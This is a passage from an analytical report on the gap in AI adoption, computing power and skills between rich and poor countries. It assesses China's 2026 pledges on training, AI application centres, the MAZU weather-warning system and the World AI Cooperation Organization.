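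UNDP has applied this history to AI most fully. Schellekens (2025), its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, presented a report that separates a capability gap from a vulnerability gap. The capability gap, familiar from the diffusion studies, is that richer countries can do more with the technology. The vulnerability gap is closer to what happened to Indian cotton, because a country can lose an industry to a technology that others use better. Schellekens named the Philippines and Viet Nam as places where workers might lose their jobs while their governments lack the money to retrain them. Much of the evidence, including an IMF index from 2023, concerns how ready countries are, so the report forecasts a divergence that has not yet been measured.

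UNDP also cited One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave computers to schoolchildren in poor countries. Many of the laptops went unused or misused because the schools lacked trained teachers, suitable local material and reliable connections. Judging by the past two centuries, it is easier to bring a technology into a country than to get it used well.

The same history can support quite a different policy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which the White House published in January 2026, also starts from the way industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. But while Xi saw in the prospect of a new divide a duty to help countries that might fall behind, the White House paper uses it to set out the Trump administration's plans for American dominance in AI, including through technology exports.

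## How wide is the AI divide, and what keeps it open?

Microsoft estimates that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That ratio is less than two to one, but on other measures it ranges from three to one to 20,000 to one, because the AI divide covers everything from using a chatbot to owning the servers it runs on.

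### How many people use AI

According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, the figure covers everyone aged 15 to 64 who has used a generative AI product. Microsoft estimates it from anonymised data on its own software and adjusts for people who use other devices, so the estimates are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone. The company conceded in *Global AI adoption in 2025* that "no single metric is perfect". Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) give the two previous data points.

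| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio between South and North has barely changed. Between the first and second quarters, use grew by about 5% in both, very slightly faster in the South. If two groups grow at the same rate, the percentage-point gap between them widens until the leading group runs out of potential new users, and the North is far from that point. Use in the South is now 56% of the North's level, close to the 55% that Comin and Mestieri found for personal computers outside the West, although they adjusted for income and Microsoft did not.

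The average for the South also combines countries with very different levels of adoption. Microsoft's three averages are consistent only if about four fifths of working-age people live in the South, so the group must include both China and India. The World Bank groups countries by income instead. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

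Those are shares of internet users, and in the poorest countries most people are not online. In 2024, 93% of people in high-income countries used the internet, but only about 27% in low-income ones, according to UN figures cited by Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang of Fudan University in Shanghai in *分化的南方* (2026), a report on the divided South. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate that nearly one person in four was using ChatGPT in the richest countries, and about one in 500 in the poorest.

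In *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) counted website visits instead of users. In May 2025, ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones. The ratio for users was about 36, so people in poor countries who use ChatGPT may also use it less often. Both counts are more than eighteen months old. They also miss most AI use in China, where other companies' chatbots dominate, which lowers the figures for upper-middle-income countries.

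The AI gap between countries looks narrower among companies than among individuals. In World Bank surveys, about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The gap is wider for AI of any kind, which 23% of formal firms in India and 43% in the United States have adopted, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. The surveys leave out informal businesses and firms with fewer than five workers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of people work in firms with fewer than ten workers, so the surveys mostly cover the stronger part of the economy.

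Poorer countries lag in adopting AI partly because of the kind of work people do there, not only because of barriers. A vegetable seller has less use for a chatbot than an accountant does. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of existing jobs in high-income countries but only about 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones.

### Computing power, money and skills

The gap is far wider in the equipment that AI runs on. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the world's data-centre capacity, middle-income countries 23% and low-income countries less than 0.1%, according to Mahler and colleagues. Per person, the United States had 200 times as many servers as middle-income countries and 20,000 times as many as low-income ones. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and the World Bank considers only 5% of the region's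 data centres ready for AI.

Counting data centres gives less reliable results. Cai and Guan give two figures for the United States, more than 5,400 and 4,438, because they used different sources. They also list about 500 each for Germany and the United Kingdom, 369 for China and 260 for the whole of Africa. Germany has more data centres than China on this list, but it does not have more computing power. The count gives a few racks in an office block the same weight as a campus that uses as much electricity as a city.

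Spending suggests that the gap in compute is widening. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) were expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than the United Arab Emirates' entire economic output of $572 billion in 2025. Brazil, one of the larger economies in the Global South, has an AI plan worth about $4 billion over four years, according to another Fudan report, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao and colleagues, 2026). The five companies were expected to spend that much about every two days. Some of their new data centres will be in developing countries, but the companies will still own them.

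Private investment is even more concentrated. Cai and Guan quote Stanford University's AI Index, which put the world total for 2025 at $344.7 billion. The United States received $285.9 billion, or 83%, China $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom $5.9 billion, leaving about $40 billion for all other countries. The comparison between the United States and China is unreliable because private investment excludes government funds, which matter a good deal in China, and much of what large companies spend out of their own profits. Most poor countries have little government funding or company spending of this kind.

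The evidence on skills is more mixed. In 2023, fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email, web search and online payments, Mahler and colleagues report. In the first half of 2025, online job advertisements were more than five times as likely to mention AI skills in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. Yet the World Bank found that middle-income countries trailed only slightly in AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Cai and Guan report that contributions from outside the United States and Europe have overtaken Europe's and are approaching the American total. Much of that work presumably comes from India and China. Middle-income countries therefore seem to be catching up in programming. But the most sought-after researchers tend to move abroad, and the United States attracts more of them than any other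 country.

Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance tried to combine many of these measures in *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）*, an index of AI governance in 40 economies. Capability, which covers computing power, algorithms and data, was the most unequal of its four dimensions. The United States scored 95.9 out of 100 and the median economy about 22.

The overall ranking deserves more caution. The centre chose the four dimensions to match Chinese ideas about governance, weighted them equally and placed China second. It filled in missing figures with data from similar countries, and its list of 40 economies leaves out most of the poorest. But the capability scores are hard to dismiss as biased toward China, since they rank the United States first. They also place China far above every other developing country. These scores, produced by Chinese scholars, are some of the better evidence that China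 is on the same side of the AI divide as the United States.

### Languages, electricity and the internet

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses and an even larger share of the good text that developers train models on, so models tend to work worst in languages with little written material online. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries where such languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. This suggests that language holds people back separately from poverty.

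The gap is narrowing for the larger languages. Microsoft attributed part of the rapid growth in Asia in early 2026 to better performance in Asian languages, with South Korea, Thailand and Japan advancing the most. Smaller languages depend more on special projects. The South African company Lelapa AI trained its model InkubaLM directly in five African languages, but Africans speak about two thousand.

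About 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa remain offline. In 2024, 32% of the region's rural schools had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet connection. Worldwide estimates of the divide depend on how it is defined. Guterres says a third of humanity is offline, while Microsoft says nearly four billion people, about half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI. Those basics presumably include more than a connection, since Microsoft also lists electricity and computing as foundations.

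The internet gap should narrow eventually, if only because rich countries have almost nobody left to connect. But being connected gives people less than it used to. Text messages work on an old phone with a weak signal, while most AI services are designed for smartphones with a steady data connection.

### What a subscription costs

Several leading AI companies have sold their standard chatbot subscription for about $20 a month, or $240 a year. According to World Bank figures, national income per person in 2024 was about $84,000 in the United States and about $1,000 in Rwanda. The subscription therefore takes 0.3% of income per person in the United States and 24% in Rwanda. At Rwanda's share, an American would pay about $1,700 a month.

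The subscription would take at least 21% of average income in any country the World Bank counted as low-income, meaning one with a national income of $1,135 or less per person in 2024, so Rwanda is not an extreme case. National income also overstates what people have to spend, because it includes the earnings of companies and the state.

A customer must also pay for the connection. Mahler and colleagues calculated that in low-income countries a mobile package with five gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of an average person's budget. Food takes about 60%. A person who bought both the data and the subscription would have almost nothing left for rent, clothes, medicine or school.

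Few people in Rwanda face that choice, because most chatbots have free versions and companies have started to charge less in some poorer countries. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees a month (less than $5), about 2% of average income there. Subscription prices therefore matter less for trying AI than for relying on it at work, where the limits of free versions soon get in the way. The cost of data is harder to avoid, since even a free chatbot needs a connection.

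### How the gap sustains itself

These shortages reinforce one another. Suppose a small company in Malawi wants to build an AI adviser for farmers that works in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language.

The company in Malawi needs computing power first. A data centre needs constant electricity, cooling, a fast connection and engineers who can repair it. Cai and Guan remark that a country's ability to build one may depend above all on its power supply. Investors who doubt that supply build elsewhere, so the company has to rent its computing from abroad.

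Renting sends money, and often data, out of the country. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at the Fudan centre, fears that the South will supply the data while the North keeps the profits. Yang (2026), in *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*, reported his view that this apparent division of labour is really a hierarchy. Jiang has a point about where the money goes. But as Mahler and colleagues note, a poor country can use AI without owning the machines, though by renting it still loses income and control over its supply.

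The company then needs developers and data. A country with few AI developers produces few collections of recorded speech, labelled crop photographs or digitised farming manuals, so it has to rely on tools that developers elsewhere trained on data from other places. These tools can give poor results even when the technology is good. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data reflected medical practice in those countries. Another tool, meant to detect eye disease in diabetics, rejected more than 20% of the photographs that nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

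Farmers who get bad advice in an awkward translation will stop asking for it. With few users, the company earns little and can't learn much about what farmers need. Its best engineer may move to Nairobi or San Francisco. By then there is almost no demand for AI in Malawi, and the next investor concludes from the sales figures that there is none.

The World Bank describes the same process in reverse in the San Francisco Bay Area, where skilled people attract companies and capital, which attract more skilled people. Cai and Guan write of a kind of class lock-in, in which people without internet access produce no good data, countries without compute cannot develop local models, and governments without technical staff cannot regulate foreign systems.

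There is good evidence for most of these links separately, but less for the loop as a whole. Nobody has yet followed a group of countries long enough to show that low AI use in one year causes low investment some years later. Low investment also has older causes, such as small markets, weak courts and expensive credit, which would hold back other industries as much as AI.

The loop also has weak points. The growth in Asia suggests that better language support can bring in users fairly quickly, at least where people already have phones and money. Cheaper applications can get around other shortages. In Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. An adviser for Malawian farmers might work the same way, and the company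 could start from a downloaded model, although running one also costs money.

Even so, such tools may be most useful to people who need the least help. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised owners of small businesses on stock, customers and marketing. Only the owners who were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. The same could easily happen between countries, with those already ahead benefiting most.

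A similar loop affects who writes the rules. Yang cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, are absent from global discussions on AI governance. More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries had. Cai and Guan point out that developing countries have the most say in the UN General Assembly, whose AI resolutions are not binding. They have much less say in the technical bodies that set standards, where a government cannot take part without engineers.

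### The Emirates, India and Rwanda

Countries in the Global South differ so widely that an average describes few of them well. In the United Arab Emirates, 73.3% of working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). IT之家 gives 70.1%, the figure for the previous quarter. Either figure puts the Emirates first in the world, at more than twice the American rate of 33.0%. More than 95% of the population is online. The government has money for data centres and has backed its own family of models, Falcon, but the country still buys its advanced chips abroad.

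India is much poorer and much larger. It scored 48.0 in the Fudan index, between Germany and Japan. The company Sarvam AI builds models in India, and the government's Bhashini programme is collecting data in more than twenty-two Indian languages. Unreliable electricity, slow broadband and adult illiteracy still hold AI back. But India has so many people that even modest use gives its engineers a home market worth serving. A small country with the same income per person would find it much harder to escape the loop.

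Rwanda, which the UN classes as a least developed country, is the only low-income country with a national AI strategy, the step advisers usually recommend first. About 32% of its people are online. A strategy helps a government decide what to buy and whom to train, but it cannot by itself make data cheap or connect the other two thirds of the population.

Cai and Guan sort developing countries into four types by what they can do and what they want from AI governance. They put India and the Emirates among the countries strong enough to shape their own rules, and Rwanda among those that mainly want AI to serve development. Small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean form a weaker group that largely borrows its rules from Europe, UNESCO or regional bodies. Southeast Asian countries are the fourth group and use regional agreements to stay flexible between the great powers. Cai and Guan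 doubt that such different countries will soon act together as a third pole beside the United States and China. They expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing power and data in local languages.

The differences also affect what kind of help each country needs. The Emirates can pay for almost anything foreign governments will let them buy. India has the engineers, but many of its firms need better power and broadband before they can use more advanced AI. In Rwanda, a new data centre would do little for people who cannot afford five gigabytes of data.

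## What did China promise, and what has it delivered?

In his keynote speech, Xi promised that over the next five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 training places, develop AI application centres with six international groupings, and bring the MAZU weather warning system to 30 countries. If the injustice he meant is a failure to share, these promises give some idea of how much China itself plans to share. They run until July 2031, so it is too early to say whether China has kept them. By December 2026, several countries were using the weather system and a centre for Southeast Asia was open, but both predated the speech.

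Xi gave no budget for any of the three promises and did not say which part of the Chinese government would pay.

### Fewer than eight training places per country a year

In the official English text, Xi promised 5,000 "opportunities in AI training and seminar programs". The Chinese wording, in China News Service's *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (2026), is a little more specific, with 5,000 places (名额) on courses (研修) about particular AI topics. The Chinese government has long invited officials and technicians from developing countries to short courses in China, usually at its own expense. It normally calls these 研修 too, so the new places are probably of this kind. But Xi did not say how long a course would last, who could apply or whether it would lead to a qualification.

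Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members. If they shared the places equally, each would get fewer than eight a year, or about 38 by 2031. Divided by population, the places would come to roughly one for every million people in developing countries outside China. Malawi, with about 22 million people, would get about 22 over the five years, and most small island states would get none.

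The programme is small by China's own standards. In 2024 Xi promised African countries alone 60,000 training places over three years, in all subjects. The programme probably won't cost much either. If each place cost $10,000, including flights and accommodation, China would spend $50 million over five years.

Thirty-eight people could still make a difference, depending on who they are. A small government may have nobody who can assess a contract for cloud services or test a foreign diagnostic tool before its hospitals buy it, so even a few people with these skills in the right ministries would help a great deal. But they would probably need months of training rather than two weeks of lectures, and they would have to stay in their jobs even though people with AI skills can often earn more abroad.

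The promised places may not all be new, because China was already running AI courses for developing countries. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation that China founded, reports that China has hosted "several" workshops on AI development, governance and application since 2024, and started more in 2026. China's weather service had separately given technical guidance to nearly 1,000 professionals from more than 100 countries by July 2026, according to People's Daily's *China's MAZU initiative expands global access to AI-powered early warnings* (2026). If all of that guidance was given in the year after MAZU's launch, weather training alone was already reaching people about as fast as the whole pledge requires. Chinese officials could reach the 5,000 total with little new training if they count such courses towards it.

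Xi set no yearly targets for the training places, so a slow start would not put China behind schedule. China News Service praised the places for teaching people to fish instead of giving them fish, and called skills the developing countries' most painful shortage. The same article cites a World Bank figure that high-income countries account for 91% of venture capital funding. A graduate from one of the poorest countries would return home to little money for new companies and hardly any computing power.

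### Six groupings and a centre in Nanning

Xi's second promise is to develop centres involving BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, two groupings of mostly large non-Western countries that include China, and four regional bodies, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC). In the official English, China will develop the centres "with" these groupings, which suggests joint projects. The Chinese text uses 面向, which means "aimed at" or "for", so China could build a centre for African countries without giving them a say in how it runs. Xi did not say where the centres would be or when they would open.

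The groupings cover most of the Global South, but unevenly. Egypt belongs to three (the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS), while Bangladesh and the Pacific island states belong to none. Some members, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are richer per person than China and have some of the world's highest rates of AI use.

The best indication of what a centre might do is the one for ASEAN, which was already operating in Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region on China's border with Viet Nam, when Xi spoke. By December 2025 it had signed up 61 AI projects from within China and 14 companies from ASEAN countries, Xinhua reported. It had also published a list of 54 business opportunities and 84 requests from ASEAN countries for particular uses of AI. Xinhua was still giving these figures in October 2026, so they don't show any progress made since the speech. Signing a project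 is also only a first step, and it would be more useful to know how many of the 84 requests led to a working product and how many people now use those products.

At the Nanning centre, researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou develop the technology, companies in Guangxi assemble it into products, and customers in Southeast Asia use them. A hospital in Laos could benefit a good deal without training its own model, especially if the project began at its request. But the arrangement gives partner countries more access to AI than ability to develop it, since most of the research and engineering stays in China. At the opening ceremony in Shanghai, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, argued that no country should remain merely a consumer of AI, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). The Nanning centre would meet his standard only if its partners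 learned to adapt and build the products themselves.

Xinhua describes the centre as a platform of the Guangxi government that is also meant to bring in investment, which suggests that public money and business both fund it. That mix is sensible for selling farm software to Thailand, but a centre that depends on finding customers will have less reason to work in Chad.

### How MAZU works

MAZU stands for Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal, and is also the name of a Chinese sea goddess who protects sailors. The China Meteorological Administration, the national weather service, presented the system at the 2025 conference as a contribution to Early Warnings for All. Guterres began that UN campaign in 2022 to protect everyone on Earth with warning systems by 2027, four years before Xi's pledge ends.

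Lin, Yu and Chen (2026) visited the weather service and described the system in *At MAZU's 'birthplace,' exploring how China's intelligent meteorological solution*, a *Global Times* article. The system has five parts. The monitoring part shows live images from China's Fengyun weather satellites and readings from ground stations. The forecasting part puts predictions from China, Europe, the United States, Japan and Germany on one screen. Some come from conventional models, which use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move, and others from AI models trained on records of past weather. A forecaster can be more confident that a valley will get heavy rain when most of the models predict it than when there is only a single prediction.

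The next part helps forecasters issue warnings, and another estimates how the weather is likely to affect people and property. Forecasters can then warn that a river will probably cover the main road by evening, which is more useful to most people than a forecast of 100 millimetres of rain. The estimates cover floods, farming, fishing boats, public health and buildings. They also cover freight on the railway between China and Europe, which probably matters more to Chinese exporters than to most of the countries receiving MAZU. Each country can also order extras from a menu of more than 100 items, including a malaria risk monitor.

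MAZU comes in two main forms. In the cloud version, forecasters view finished maps and forecasts over the internet, which suits countries with hardly any data centres because they need no powerful computers of their own. But the connection may fail in a storm, and the system works better if it can take in local measurements. The on-site version fits into a national weather service's own systems and daily work.

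At the COP31 climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, the weather service launched a third option, a box that runs MAZU locally. Global Times' *China’s Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026) reported that the box combines storage, computing, networking and a display. It can connect by cable, 5G or satellite, or work without a connection, and it uses local observations to forecast the next few hours. This could be the most useful of the three versions for a country with unreliable connections.

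The Shanghai Meteorological Service, like the China Meteorological Administration, is exporting the system. China Daily's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (June 2026) reported that the Shanghai service was rolling out its own version, for hazards in cities, across dozens of developing countries. This rollout also began before Xi's promise.

### Evidence that it helps

The fullest account from a recipient comes from Furrukh Bashir, head of research and development at the Pakistan Meteorological Department. He told Lin and colleagues that Pakistani forecasters used to have plenty of weather data, but it was spread across separate workstations in different formats. They also had few instruments in remote mountains, and communications often broke down. MAZU put the data in one place and helped them estimate what a storm would do. He said it improved their analysis of rainfall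 and flash-flood risk in the 2026 monsoon and gave the disaster authorities extra days to organise evacuations.

Bashir uses the system, which makes him a better witness than its makers. But he was speaking to a Communist Party newspaper, and the article appeared on 27 July, when Pakistan's monsoon usually has about two months left. He gave no example of a flood that forecasters would have missed without MAZU. The system can also only partly solve the mountain problem he mentioned, because satellites can detect clouds over a valley with no rain gauge but measure the rain that reaches the ground less reliably.

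People's Daily reported that meteorologists in Mongolia used data from MAZU to correctly forecast major sandstorms. China News Service reported that a dock worker at the port of Doraleh in Djibouti now gets warnings of extreme weather 24 hours ahead, by text message and on electronic displays. Because the warnings come by text message, MAZU can benefit many people who don't use chatbots.

People's Daily says MAZU has "industry-leading forecasting accuracy" but gives no figures. Meteorologists normally judge warnings by how many dangerous events they caught, how many warnings were false and how much notice people had. Suppose a country has 20 serious floods in a year, and forecasters using MAZU issue 24 flood warnings, 16 of them correct. They have caught 80% of the floods, but a third of their warnings were false, and people who have evacuated unnecessarily may ignore later warnings. Comparing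 these results with those from the year before MAZU arrived would show whether the system had improved the warnings.

Even that comparison would not show how much Chinese AI contributed. MAZU displays forecasts from European and American models as well as Chinese ones, and a forecaster who correctly predicts a flood may have relied on any of them. Much of the benefit in Pakistan seems to have come from having all the information on one screen.

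### Which 30 countries count?

When Xi spoke, MAZU was already operating in seven countries: Pakistan, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Jordan, Mongolia, the Solomon Islands and Sri Lanka (Peng, 2026, *China’s AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South*). People's Daily reports that more than 40 others receive the free cloud version, but Peng wrote only that 40 had tested it, which does not show that they rely on it every day.

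In the official English text, China promises to "enable 30 countries to use" MAZU. If using the cloud version counts, China had probably met this target before Xi announced it. The Chinese text suggests a harder target because it uses 落地, literally "to land", which in business and policy usually means putting a plan into practice on the ground. If the pledge means 30 working local installations and the first seven count, China must add 23 by July 2031, or between four and five a year. That looks achievable, especially if a country needs only a box.

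Peng's July 2026 count of seven countries may include one where the system was not yet in full use. Sri Lanka was among the seven, but on 1 November China delivered one of the new boxes there, with special modules for aviation and shipping, and Global Times expected it to start regular service by the end of the year. The box may instead be an addition to a system that already worked. Delivery also does not guarantee use, since some laptops delivered to schools stayed in cupboards.

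It is also unclear what the recipients pay. People's Daily calls the service "affordable", which does not mean free. The initial installation may cost less than maintaining the equipment, paying for its connection and training new forecasters when the old ones leave. Xi did not say whether China would cover these running costs after 2031.

### Eight actions without numbers

On the day of the speech, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, and other departments released a plan for international cooperation on AI, titled 人工智能合作发展行动计划. The English names in Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) and Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) are both close to the Chinese. Johanna Costigan's version for DigiChina, "AI Development Cooperation Action Plan", makes the plan sound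 more like foreign aid, because aid agencies call their work "development cooperation".

The plan has eight actions:

| Action | Main content |
|---|---|
| Data | Data flows across borders, shared collections of text in many languages |
| Computing power | Computing services for developing countries, linked facilities, green energy |
| Open source | Shared models, algorithms and tools, which countries can adapt |
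| Applications | Cooperation in science, manufacturing, medicine, education, farming and government |
| Skills | Joint university training, occupational standards, public understanding of AI |
| Rules | Compatible technical standards and closer alignment of national rules |
| Safety | Exchange of information on cyber threats, joint emergency response |
| Ethics | Privacy, fairness, less algorithmic bias, public scientific resources for the Global South |

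The Chinese text, which Beijing News published in full, is about a page long and contains no sums, dates or targets. Most of its sentences have no subject, and their verbs are "promote", "encourage", "support" and "jointly build". They may describe what China will do or what it thinks everybody should do. Lexis China had to choose between these readings in its English translation, and wrote that "China will deepen cooperation" and support capacity building in developing countries. English readers therefore see a Chinese commitment that the original at most implies.

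The action on computing power comes closest to a promise. It proposes to provide developing countries with 普惠 computing services. The word means roughly "inclusive" or "for everyone's benefit", and Chinese officials also use it for small loans to people whom banks usually turn away. Such loans are cheap, but borrowers still repay them, so the computing may well be cheap rather than free. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) has an even weaker version, in which the plan calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services", with no mention of developing countries.

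The missing numbers matter most for computing power, where the gap between countries is widest. Even a million hours of AI chip time a year, split equally among the world's 25 low-income countries, would keep fewer than five chips running continuously in each. That might be enough for a university group to adapt a small model to a local language, but it would be far too little to serve a country's schools. Without a figure, nobody can tell whether the plan offers more or less than this.

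China may also find computing power harder to give away than training. American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, and its own companies want the ones it has. China News Service quoted He Dong, chief economist of an organisation that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, as saying that the region depends heavily on outside suppliers for high-end chips and the equipment to make them. The plan's other idea is to build green energy and data centres together. This would be slower than renting out time in a Chinese data centre, but it would leave equipment in the partner country.

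The plan's action on data concerns a resource that poor countries do have. It proposes "trusted data spaces", arrangements that let organisations in several countries use each other's data under agreed rules, often without handing over copies. It also proposes that countries build and share collections of text in many languages. A shared collection could help the imaginary company in Malawi that needs recordings of Chichewa to train an adviser for farmers, because it would not have to record thousands of hours of speech by itself.

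But Chinese developers could use the same recordings, and they have far more computing power. The plan does not settle who would own a shared collection or whether the people who supplied the speech would get anything in return. Those terms would determine whether the exchange was fair or whether Malawi was providing the raw material for somebody else's product, which is the division of labour that Jiang Tianjiao fears.

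The remaining six actions are mostly exhortations. Few governments would object to compatible standards or less biased algorithms, and China can't deliver either alone. The list may become more concrete if someone takes charge of it. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably" a to-do list for the World AI Cooperation Organization, although the plan never names the organisation.

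### The conference's statement

The conference also produced a chair's statement, available in English in Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). The host of a meeting issues such a statement on its own authority, and the other participants do not sign it or vote on it. This one therefore does not bind the more than 100 countries and international organisations that sent people to Shanghai, or prove that they agreed with every line.

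The statement calls for giving capacity building a prominent place in AI governance, but its practical points are cautious. It favours open source "in a responsible manner", with respect for intellectual property and "the independent choices of enterprises", so a Chinese company could keep its next model private without contradicting it. It also calls for orderly data flows between countries and for data to be "manageable, controllable and traceable". The cooperation plan also mentions secure flows but puts more emphasis on making them easy and efficient. Both documents would encourage a hospital in Kenya to pool medical images with one in Shanghai, though doing so would probably involve a good deal of paperwork.

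Other Chinese agencies also released plans that day. One on AI ethics, which China's industry ministry helped to guide, calls on countries to strengthen risk management and their capacity to govern AI, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*, a page from a civil-society project on digital policy. China's internet regulator published an initiative on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Developing countries seeking Chinese help in July 2026 therefore had at least four documents to consult, of which only Xi's speech contained numbers.

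### What came of the earlier initiatives

China had been announcing international AI initiatives for nearly three years by then. In October 2023 Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, whose text China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology. It sets out principles, such as giving equal weight to development and security and building consensus through dialogue, but makes no measurable commitments against which to judge its results.

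In 2024 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building, which passed by consensus, and then published its own AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The resolution is not binding, but getting every member state to accept it was a diplomatic success. The workshops that followed are the clearest result for developing countries. The World Internet Conference presents them as China "earnestly implementing" the resolution, and says that training helps partner countries turn from importers of technology into independent innovators. That is a lot to expect from a workshop, and checking it would require following up with participants a few years later.

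China announced two more initiatives in 2025. In July, that year's Shanghai conference published the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". In September, China proposed an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative at a meeting at UN headquarters in New York, according to *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth* (Liu, 2026), written for People's Daily. "AI+" is the Chinese government's name for using AI in ordinary industries, and the label also appears in the Nanning centre's list of opportunities.

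Researchers at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance think that AI governance has been moving from principles to institutions, training and projects since the 2025 plan. China's record gives this some support. The World AI Cooperation Organization went from a proposal to an agreement with 29 signatures in a year, and MAZU reached seven countries in about the same time. But the researchers also write that the advantages in computing power, data and models remain concentrated in a few countries and leading companies. The projects are still far too small to change that.

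Most of the evidence about these projects comes from the Chinese government and its media. The NDRC publishes a yearly collection of cases called *AI from China Benefits the World*, with ten in the 2026 edition. Xinhua calls them "compelling stories" and reports that they cover more countries and more kinds of use than before. Such cases can show that a project worked somewhere, and officials elsewhere may learn from them. But the NDRC picks them to show what China has contributed, so it has little reason to include training or weather systems that went unused.

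## What can the World AI Cooperation Organization do?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the part of China's offer that is supposed to give other governments a share in decisions. If the injustice is mainly that poor countries have too little say, WAICO should be a better remedy than training courses or weather forecasts. By early December 2026, thirty-eight governments had signed the founding agreement, but WAICO was still mostly a plan that China was working to turn into a functioning body.

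### From a proposal to 38 signatures

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly" and contrasted his plan with an industry that a few Western companies dominate. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, the body would give every country a seat regardless of its economic weight, and offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. The word "Launched" in the headline was premature, since the organisation had no treaty or members for almost another year.

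Xi promoted the idea himself at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that China was stepping up its preparations when officials presented their white paper on global governance on 17 June 2026. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July, with Guterres present.

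China is one of the 29 signatories that news agencies reported, though some reports left this unclear. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, wrote that 29 countries had signed an agreement "with China", which would make 30. But the Russian news agency Sputnik counted Russia, China and 27 others, and Paulinus (2026), in *China, Russia, Brazil, 26 other countries to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, gave the same total in a Nigerian newspaper. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also supports this total, since it counts six named countries, ten African ones and twelve Asian ones, which makes 28 without China.

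Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Yicai, a Shanghai business news service.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and five others | Brunei, Iran, Viet Nam |
| Africa | Ten countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
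| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

That makes 37, and another country had joined by 9 November, when China's Foreign Ministry gave the total as 38. The ministry calls all 38 "founding members", including those that missed the ceremony. Seven of the late signatures came on 31 July, so that may have been the last day to join as a founding member.

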